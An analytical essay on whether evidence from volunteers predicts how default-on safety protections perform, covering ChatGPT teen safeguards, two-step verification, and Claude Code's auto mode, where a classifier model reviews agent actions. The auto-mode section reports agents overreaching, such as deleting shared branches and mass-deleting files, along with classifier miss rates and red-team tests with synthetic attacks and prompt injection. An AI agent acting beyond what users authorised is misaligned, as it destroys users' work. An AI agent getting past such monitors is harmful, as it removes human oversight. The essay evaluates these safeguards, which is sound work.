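| Rollback rule | Restore the old default if harm is clearly more than 10% above the holdback group's rate; daily checks with a fixed overall false alarm rate; limit not reached |

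## Protections for minors and accounts: from optional to automatic

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers went from optional to largely automatic in less than a year. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that families had to set up themselves. The following January, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced software that estimates which accounts belong to minors, so that extra safeguards apply without anyone opting in. ChatGPT for Teens followed in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model.

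Only some of the protections became automatic. The teen mode limits sensitive content and reminds teenagers to take breaks, and they can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. According to OpenAI, Quiet Hours, when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, and alerts about a possible crisis still require a linked parent. OpenAI can't make the alerts a default for everyone, because without a link it has no parent to contact.

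### When a parent opts in and a child is affected

To set up the controls, a parent invites a teenager to connect accounts and the teenager has to accept, or the teenager can invite the parent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. Either of them can unlink at any time, and parents can't read the teenager's chats, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. An active joiner is therefore a parent and a teenager who both agree. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many of these pairs there are.

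Independent surveys give some idea of which families could join. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026) surveyed 1,458 American parents of 13- to 17-year-olds. Only 51% said their teenager used chatbots, although 64% of teenagers said they did. About three in ten parents weren't sure. Among higher-income parents, 56% had talked to their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% of those in households earning less than $30,000 a year. Three in ten lower-income parents were comfortable with a teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 18% of all parents.

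If the parents who talk about chatbots are also the ones linking accounts, linked teenagers will come disproportionately from families that discourage emotional conversations with a chatbot. Crisis alerts would then have less to detect among them than among other teenagers. Parents' lack of time or knowledge could have a similar effect. In The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds*, the policy researcher Jessica Galissaire says parents with limited digital knowledge or little time may find parental controls particularly hard to use.

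The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Some parents will link accounts because they have found signs of self-harm, and their children are at higher risk than average. None of these surveys measured harm, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

Suppose a million teenagers use an assistant and 10% have an account linked to a parent's. In a year, 2 in 1,000 linked teenagers and 5 in 1,000 of the others have a conversation that should trigger an alert. Even if the alerts never fail, parents will receive them for only 200 of the 4,700 conversations, or about 4%, while a trial among linked families would find that every alert was delivered.

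Ratings from families who use parental controls have the same weakness. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids' Digital Lives* (2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia. Among families with access to a smartphone, 49% had parental controls on it. Among families that used controls on any device, 81% to 86% of parents and children said the controls worked. Parents whose children had found a way around the controls may have stopped using them, and would then be missing from these ratings.

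Stated interest doesn't predict uptake any better. In the Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026), 89% of parents of teenage chatbot users said they would find it helpful to be warned when a teenager asks a concerning question. Saying so takes less effort than linking two accounts, which also requires the teenager's agreement.

### Deciding who is a teenager

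Age prediction doesn't require a parent to act, but it can misclassify people. It uses signals such as the account's age, hours of activity, conversation topics and the age the user gave.

Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the age-prediction software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder, covering the same report, puts the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week. If the error rate applied to all of them, ChatGPT would treat about 12 million minors as adults. The real number is probably different, because teenagers who give their true age don't depend on the prediction.

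TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults whom ChatGPT had placed in the teen mode. Some of them thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. The article gives no error rate. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, of whom perhaps 900 million are adults, so each percentage point of error would affect about 9 million adults.

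According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company notifies people whose accounts it moves into the teen mode, and adults can leave by verifying their age. Adults who don't bother stay in the mode, so a high retention rate would include people it was never intended for, as well as minors who have no legitimate way out.

An independent test suggests that the software misses far more than 12% of minors on some accounts. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes the test, which was run by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media. Fowler is affiliated with the institute. Over a week, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but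 none of the accounts switched to teen mode.

If the software missed each young user independently 12% of the time, it would miss both of two users only 1.4% of the time. The test accounts must therefore have differed from the accounts behind the 12% figure. They may have been too new, or the testers may have failed to reproduce signals such as a teenager's usual hours of use. In either case, a real 13-year-old who claims to be an adult could go at least a week without the protections.

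Results from linked families would not have revealed this problem, since OpenAI already knows that a linked teenager is a teenager. Suppose a content filter stops 80% of harmful material for every minor it covers. A trial among linked teenagers would show 80%. If age prediction misses 12% of minors, the filter stops 0.88 × 80%, or about 70%, across all minors. If the missed minors also encounter three times as much harmful material as the others, perhaps because they lied about their age to get it, the figure drops to about 57%.

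### Tests before and after the teen mode

In July and early August 2026, the Institute tested ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts had the new mode and repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts. It used more than 4,000 prompts across both rounds.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But where clinical reviewers thought a reply should include a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The Institute also found that ChatGPT did not meet its 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms it treats as red lines.

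These comparisons don't show that the teen mode caused the decline, because any other change to the model between the rounds would also affect the results. Chance could also explain the falls in referrals if the samples were small. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, each round would need about 150 to 180 independent replies for a ten-point fall to be statistically significant. The tests also understate the overall effect of teen protections. OpenAI was already giving extra safeguards to users who said they were under 18, so the tests compared two protected versions of ChatGPT.

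The parental alerts depended on the account's history. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in some cases for up to an hour, and received no alerts. The only four alerts they received were on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

OpenAI disputes the findings. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, a spokesperson said the controls can take hours to take effect and most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and that none of them produced timely alerts.

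If the delay is real, a trial among early adopters would overstate how well the alerts protect newcomers. Parents who linked their accounts months ago would have active alerts, but a parent who links after a frightening evening would have none that night. The trial would also overstate protection if alerts depend on accumulated history, as the Institute suspects.

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes an earlier test of the optional controls. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teenage account and found problems with age assurance and delayed enforcement. Similar problems appeared in the 2026 tests. Testers can detect a delay in activating a setting with a single account, because the delay affects anyone who has just switched the setting on, whether or not they are a typical user, but they can't use that account to estimate how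 many teenagers would refuse a parent's invitation.

### Reminders that a teenager can dismiss

A break reminder protects a teenager only if the teenager takes a break. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, OpenAI promises more frequent reminders for teenagers who use ChatGPT for extended periods. It later reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of their conversations with a reminder.

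The Indian Express notes that OpenAI published this figure to show that its measures were working. But the figure comes without a comparison group that saw no reminder, and some conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. If conversations end at a constant rate and would last another 10 minutes on average without a reminder, about 39% would end within five minutes. If they would last another 20 minutes on average, about 22% would. Taking "nearly half" to mean 48%, the reminder would account for 9 percentage points in the first case and 26 in the second.

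Even a true effect of 26 points wouldn't show that the reminder reduces the time teenagers spend on ChatGPT, because they may come back ten minutes later. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random group and comparing total time over several weeks.

TikTok's 60-minute daily limit for teenagers shows why total time matters. The limit is on by default, but a teenager who reaches it can enter a passcode and keep watching. Internal documents that emerged in litigation showed that the limit had little effect on how long teenagers spent in the app. Teenagers who enter the passcode every day still count as having kept the default. An opt-in trial would probably have made the limit look more effective, since people who ask for a limit usually want to stop.

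Retention is also hard to interpret for Instagram's Teen Accounts, because Instagram places teenagers in them automatically and those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the main protections. High retention could mean that parents refused or that teenagers never asked. Showing that the protections work requires testing what teenagers can still see and who can still message them, which retention doesn't measure.

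In August 2026 Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram as part of a settlement worth up to $18 billion, and a New Mexico court ordered it to overhaul its protections for teenagers. Whether the limits reduce use will depend partly on how easily teenagers can dismiss them.

ChatGPT's learning tools are also easy to bypass. A parent or teenager can schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode and ChatGPT guides students through a problem. According to Fowler, ChatGPT offered a button to show the answer 43% of the time during Study Hours that a parent had set. A teenager could also leave Study Mode by deleting a short prefix from the prompt.

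Few teenagers seem to use Study Mode. More than 180,000 used it in one week, according to OpenAI figures reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026). If about 100 million minors still use ChatGPT each week, that is around 0.2%. Students who seek out guided exercises probably differ from those who want a finished essay, so good results among the 0.2% would be weak evidence for making Study Mode the default for everyone's homework.

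OpenAI also says users with access to the teen mode sent more messages about education. But teenagers who give their real age enter the mode automatically, and they may already do more schoolwork on ChatGPT than teenagers who claim to be adults.

### Two-step verification

Two-step verification asks for a second proof of identity at sign-in, such as a tap on the owner's phone. Someone who has stolen only the password can't get in. The owner doesn't have to recognise an attack or remember a warning, so the protection needs little of their attention.

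Google began enrolling accounts in two-step verification automatically in 2021, starting with those that already had a suitable backup, such as a recovery phone. It later reported that fewer of the enrolled accounts were compromised, but it didn't compare them with similar accounts randomly left unenrolled. Other changes, such as better detection of stolen passwords, may therefore explain part of the drop.

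Results from volunteers can still be misleading, even for a protection like two-step verification. People who choose it may also use a different password for every site. Suppose that without two-step verification, 5 in 10,000 of their accounts would be compromised each year, compared with 20 in 10,000 accounts of passive users. If it stops 80% of compromises in both groups, it would prevent 4 per 10,000 accounts each year among volunteers and 16 per 10,000 among passive users.

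| | Compromises per 10,000 accounts without the protection | With it | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Passive users | 20 | 4 | 16 |

A developer that expected the default to prevent 4 compromises per 10,000 accounts among passive users would underestimate the benefit fourfold. Applying the 80% reduction to passive users' own starting rate would give the correct estimate. The developer can easily measure that rate before the switch, because passive users don't yet have the protection.

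The drawbacks seen among volunteers are less likely to carry over to passive users. Volunteers have a phone ready when they turn the setting on, but a passive user may have an old number on file and lose access to the account. The protection also depends partly on the account owner, who can defeat it by approving a fraudulent sign-in or typing a code into a fake page. Passive users may make these mistakes more often.

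### Protections that act alone and protections that need a response

Volunteers should predict a default's results better when a protection acts by itself than when it depends on what the user does. To see why, split the protection into three steps:

share of harm prevented = r × a × s

Here r is the share of at-risk users whom the system recognises, a is the share of dangerous situations in which the protection acts, and s is the share of those cases in which someone then responds as needed. The formula assumes the three are unrelated and everyone faces the same risk. For a filter that removes harmful content, s is 1.

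Suppose a filter and a warning each act in 90% of dangerous situations. The system recognises all volunteers and 88% of the other minors. Volunteers heed 80% of the warnings, and the other minors heed 30%.

| | Volunteers | Passive users |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 90% | 0.88 × 0.9 × 1 = 79% |
| Warning | 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.88 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 24% |

The volunteers' result is slightly too high for the filter and three times too high for the warning. Most of that difference comes from the invented response rates, but passive users in Sacramento did respond less to electricity prices than volunteers did.

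The real cases fit the distinction to varying degrees.

| Protection | Whose response it needs | Would volunteers' results predict the default's? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of sexual roleplay | Nobody's | Probably, for minors whom ChatGPT recognises |
| Age prediction | Nobody's, unless it misclassifies an adult | No, because linked teenagers don't need it |
| Parental alerts | A parent and a teenager who link, then a parent who acts | Poorly, and they can't reach families without a link |
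| Break reminders and TikTok's limit | The teenager's | Poorly, because volunteers are more likely to want to stop |
| Study Hours | The teenager's | Poorly, because an unwilling student can leave Study Mode |
| Two-step verification | The owner's at sign-in, but with little attention | Fairly well for the share of attacks stopped, less well for the number |

Age prediction is the clearest exception. It acts on its own, but no one could have predicted its errors from experience with the optional controls, because OpenAI added the prediction step when it made the protections automatic. Crisis referrals show another limit. ChatGPT can fail to name a hotline for any user, so volunteers' chats could reveal that fault, but they would be a poor guide to how many teenagers call the number when it appears.

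None of these companies has published results for the same protection among both volunteers and passive users, so the cases can't confirm the distinction directly. A three-arm trial with both a filter and a warning could test it by measuring whether the gap between volunteers and passive users is smaller for the filter.

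## Claude Code's auto mode: from opt-in preview to default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default permission setting in Claude Code in August 2026, it published several kinds of evidence, so outsiders can audit the decision item by item. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It blocks those it judges dangerous, and the agent then usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

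### From preview to default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permission prompts altogether and advised people to use it in isolated environments. Developers had to start Claude Code with a special option and then select the mode. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve auto mode first. The early users were therefore people who wanted auto mode and worked for organisations that allowed it.

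Anthropic made auto mode available on the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. In the first week of June, it extended the mode to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, if they set an opt-in variable (Anthropic, 2026). Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*.

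On 22 October, Anthropic added a notice that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. By November, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider. Organisations with a special configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

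### Whom the new default reached

Claude Code starts a terminal session in the mode typed at launch. If there is none, it uses the saved setting, and if there is no saved setting, it uses the built-in default. That default used to be manual mode, so people who carefully read every command had no reason to save a setting. On 14 August, Claude Code began starting their new sessions in auto mode, with a notice the first time. People who had saved bypass mode, which skips the prompts, kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch.

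Anthropic supports the change partly by noting that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. In a terminal, this requires a launch option or a saved setting, and both override the default. The new default therefore did not affect the users with the most to gain from automatic review. It may still reduce bypassing over time, because new users who never tire of prompts have less reason to turn them off.

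Users can return to Manual mode with a keyboard shortcut or save it as their own default, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many have done so. The figure would also be hard to interpret, because Manual mode's prompts for shell commands now offer a switch to auto mode. A user who deliberately switched out of auto mode may later accept that offer just to stop the prompts.

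Anthropic also does not appear to have published rates of harm since the switch, though the press has reported individual accidents. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a now-deleted Reddit post in which a developer said Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar loss, most of which the developer recovered. Neither article gives the permission mode, so these accidents are not evidence for or against auto mode. Judging its safety would require a rate of accidents, because the number of accidents in auto mode will rise as more sessions use it, even if it is safer.

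The classifier has also changed. In March it ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, and by November it normally ran on Sonnet 5, with a longer list of actions to block. Anthropic's (2026) release notes for early November list further changes, including to what happens when the server can't check an action. The published test results are for earlier versions.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the tests from the time of the preview. The August announcement adds a study with paid testers, an analysis of real sessions, a productivity figure and tests by two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs.

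| Evidence | Sample | Comparison | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions, March | 52 real actions from employees' sessions | None | Auto mode missed 17% | How often does the classifier miss real overreach? |
| Ordinary actions, March | 10,000 employee actions | None | Auto mode blocked 0.4% | How often does it block harmless work? |
| Planted commands, August | 1,053 paid testers, one command each | Tester and classifier on the same commands | Testers stopped 143, auto mode 937 | Does it catch more obvious dangers than a typical person? |
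| Real sessions, May and June | Flagged sessions from accounts that allow data use | Manual approval and auto mode | Serious unrequested harm in 6.3% and 2.4% | Which flagged sessions more often contained harm? |
| Pull requests | Team and Enterprise adopters | Not specified | About 25% more with auto mode | Do people who adopt it produce more? |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks added to real coding work | Before and after improvements | Misses fell from 12% to 7% | Did the improvements help? |
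| Trajectory Labs | 72 attack scenarios, ten attempts each | Auto mode, bypass mode and a rival product | No attack succeeded in auto mode | Can planted instructions hijack the agent? |

The productivity figure and the comparison of real sessions may be biased because users chose their own mode. The other results don't depend on who opted in, although each has its own limits.

### Misses and false blocks in March

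An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions of this kind from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

Auto mode missed about nine of the 52 overreaching actions in the sample. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only overreach that someone noticed, and the miss rate could be higher for overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage of the classifier, which may have made the result look slightly better than it would on new cases. In a separate test on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, auto mode missed 5.7%.

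The 52 actions can't show whether the classifier is better than people. Some of them are in the sample only because an employee refused them, so people necessarily have a perfect record on those.

At a false block rate of 0.4%, the classifier wrongly blocked about 40 of the 10,000 actions. The rate could be higher at other companies because, by default, the classifier treats only the user's current project as trusted. Help Net Security notes that it may therefore block a routine upload to a company's own storage until an administrator adds that storage to the trusted list.

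Even a low rate adds up over a session. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes companies that adopted the mode. One of them, Gusto, found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But if a session contains 26 harmless actions and each has a 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one is

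1 − 0.996^26 ≈ 10%

False blocks alone could therefore account for Gusto's figure. Someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out how many blocks prevented harm.

### The planted commands

For the August study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

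Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and allowed six that they refused. The other two numbers in the table follow from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Nobody in the study chose between manual approval and auto mode, so differences between people who opt in and people who don't can't explain the result. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, which suggests that these testers would have added little as a second check. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed level.

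The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose. People probably read prompts more carefully when a mistake could destroy their own work, so the study may understate how well users protect their own projects. But the testers could also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Still, real users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match auto mode on these commands.

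A more important limit is the kind of danger the study tested. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the March tests, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to overwrite the code's shared history. The user knows what they meant, while the classifier has to infer it from the conversation. That advantage doesn't help with commands that are clearly dangerous whatever the user meant, like those in the study. The study therefore provides little evidence about cases where a careful user would do best against the classifier.

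Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it planted. If there were only ten, each shown to about a hundred testers, auto mode's 89% would be much less precise than the sample size suggests, because the classifier would tend to treat the same command the same way each time.

### The flagged sessions

Unlike the tester study, the analysis of real sessions covers people's own projects. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10, which includes deleting rows from a live database, unrequested harm was more than twice as common in manually approved sessions as in auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were in each group, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

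This comparison includes only sessions that passed three filters. The first was consent to data use, which probably excluded many companies with confidential code.

The second filter was the safety pipeline, which picked the sessions for review. As in the earlier example of harm per flagged session, a mode can look safer because the pipeline flags more of its harmless sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 / 2.4), auto mode had more detected harm per session overall. Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged either kind.

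The third filter was the user's choice of mode. In one account that Vorwerck collected, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when a session touches production systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

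Suppose that serious unrequested harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode is on. Suppose also that production work makes up 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The expected rates are then

manual approval: 0.59 × 10% + 0.41 × 1% ≈ 6.3%

auto mode: 0.16 × 10% + 0.84 × 1% ≈ 2.4%

These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's result even though auto mode prevents nothing in the example. The comparison could also understate auto mode's benefit, because people use it for long tasks that they leave unattended, and a session with more actions has more chances to go wrong.

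The two groups may also have used different software. Auto mode doesn't support some older models, so the manual sessions could include models that make more mistakes. The Pro plan gained access to auto mode partway through the period. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) reports that on 19 June, auto mode began to block several destructive commands unless the user had explicitly requested them, so the 2.4% may average over at least two sets of rules.

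Anthropic could remove some of these problems with data it probably has. It could compare auto mode and manual approval sessions by the same person, on the same model and kind of task, and report harm as a share of all sessions. The remaining uncertainty would come mainly from why that person chose auto mode for some sessions and manual approval for others.

### Pull requests and interruptions

Anthropic doesn't say whether its figure of 25% more pull requests is relative to colleagues who don't use auto mode or to the adopters' own earlier output. If the comparison is with colleagues, the adopters may just be people who use the agent more. Martin Emde, who works on developer tools at Gusto, started 2,425 Claude Code sessions between December and early August, roughly ten a day. People who use the agent that much would probably ship more code than their colleagues in any mode.

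Comparing people with their own earlier output would remove fixed differences between them, but newer models or a busy month could still explain part of the rise. Either way, the figure is for people who wanted fewer interruptions. A passive user who starts one short task at a time and watches it finish would gain less. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the code.

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This mostly confirms that auto mode works as Anthropic designed it, because removing prompts removes interruptions. The figure measures convenience and doesn't show whether the agent worked safely during the longer stretches.

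The health technology company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, across every department. Many of them must have been passive users who didn't choose the mode, so the company's experience could have provided evidence about this group. Vorwerck describes the employees' relief at no longer having to watch their agents, but gives no count of accidents before or after the change.

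### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

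The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both these new attacks and the ones Anthropic had used to make its improvements. If the new attacks alone had started at 12%, the rate would have fallen to about 8% (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02). That would still be an improvement, but as Anthropic points out, it doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

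Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded when OpenAI's coding product, Codex, used a comparable automatic review. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the Claude models in bypass mode, which has no additional safeguards. That left almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent, so the test is much better evidence about the models' own resistance than about auto mode's effect.

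The finding of no successful attacks in 720 attempts is also less certain than the number of attempts implies, because they covered only 72 scenarios. If all ten attempts at each scenario always ended the same way, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% on the attack success rate, instead of 0.4%. Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Attackers who can practise against the current models and classifier may do better, and they have more reason to try now that auto mode is the default.

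Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and doubts that any version could stop an attack hidden in a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project. The independent stress test with planted commands also covers difficult cases rather than ordinary use.

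### The average user and the careful reviewer

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It said the mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the effort. In August, it concluded that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The two statements are compatible because they compare auto mode with different users, but the August evidence doesn't show whether auto mode is a regression for people who approve actions carefully.

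Anthropic's evidence about the typical user goes beyond the planted commands. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but users do push back elsewhere, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had also created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode doesn't apply the broadest rules. The new default may help users with such rules most. It could move them to auto mode, unlike people who bypass prompts altogether.

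The argument for judging a default by the average user is that defaults apply to people who don't choose a setting. If most of them approve nearly everything, keeping Manual mode as the default for a careful minority exposes the majority to more harm. Careful reviewers can switch back to Manual mode in seconds. Frequent prompts also encourage people to bypass them. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because its engineers were bypassing prompts, and full auto-approval becomes more common as users gain experience.

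However, an average can hide a loss for some people. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether every tester had about a 14% chance of noticing the danger, or whether a few would have stopped nearly every dangerous command and the rest almost none. If a careful reviewer is someone who stops 95% of dangerous commands, up to about 14% of the testers could have been careful reviewers (13.6 / 95).

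If 10% were, the other 90% must have stopped about 4.5% to produce the observed average. The table assumes that auto mode performs equally well for both groups.

| | Dangerous commands missed per 1,000, manual approval | Missed per 1,000, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers (10%) | 50 | 110 |
| Everyone else (90%) | 955 | 110 |
| Average | 864 | 110 |

The average improves greatly, even though misses more than double for careful reviewers. Anthropic's August results are consistent with this table, and they are equally consistent with a population in which nobody is careful and everyone gains.

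Careful reviewers may face a disproportionate share of dangerous commands, because people who look after production systems have good reason to be careful. In the example, though, they would have to face more than 93% of all dangerous commands before auto mode increased the total number of misses. The new default could also cause harm by encouraging people to give the agent more dangerous work. On the study's figures, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through than under manual approval. These calculations concern obvious dangers. The margins would be smaller for overreach, where auto mode catches less and an attentive user probably catches more.

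The evidence therefore supports auto mode as the default for typical users, at least against clearly dangerous commands. Separate results for careful reviewers probably wouldn't change that decision, but they could change what Anthropic tells those users. Someone who reads every command sees a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode, but has no data to help them judge whether switching back would make them safer. An administrator whose team manages live databases also lacks that data.

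One objection to separate results for careful reviewers is that they may not be a stable group. The testers' catch rate fell over a session, which suggests that the same person may read the fifth prompt and ignore the sixtieth. If so, even people who consider themselves careful could be better off with auto mode in long sessions. Anthropic could test this by planting several commands at different points in each session and checking whether the same people keep catching them.

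### The comparison that would settle it

The remaining question is whether starting sessions in auto mode reduces serious harm among people who keep the default, and whether it increases harm among those who reviewed carefully before. Anthropic could have answered it with a randomised comparison in the five weeks between general availability on 10 July and the change of default on 14 August. A full three-arm trial was unnecessary, because everyone could already use auto mode. Two groups would have been enough:

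1. Take all Pro, Max and Team accounts without a saved permission mode, since these are the ones that the new default would move.
2. Use their earlier sessions to sort them by how carefully they review. Useful signs include how long they take to answer prompts, how often they refuse an action and whether they have broad allow rules.
3. Within each level of care, randomly start half of the accounts in Manual mode and half in auto mode. Assign whole organisations on the Team plan, and let everyone switch.
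4. Offer both groups the same models for the same weeks, and keep the classifier's rules fixed.
5. Compare serious unrequested harm per 10,000 sessions and per account, counting everyone in the group to which chance assigned them. Review flagged sessions and a random sample of the others, and hide the permission mode from reviewers wherever possible.

Consent to data use would still limit which sessions reviewers could read, but the other two filters would no longer distort the comparison.

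Detecting a change in harm would take fewer sessions for the average user than for careful reviewers. If serious unrequested harm occurred in 10 of every 10,000 sessions under the old default, detecting a fall to 5 would require about 47,000 independent sessions in each group. Careful reviewers would have fewer accidents, so detecting a rise among them from 2 to 4 per 10,000 would take about 118,000 of their sessions in each group. If they supplied a tenth of all sessions, each group would need about 1.2 million sessions in total, and more after accounting for repeated sessions from the same user.

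Anthropic could reduce the total by oversampling careful reviewers. It could still run a version of the trial by randomly starting some new accounts in Manual mode, but new users have no earlier sessions showing how carefully they review.
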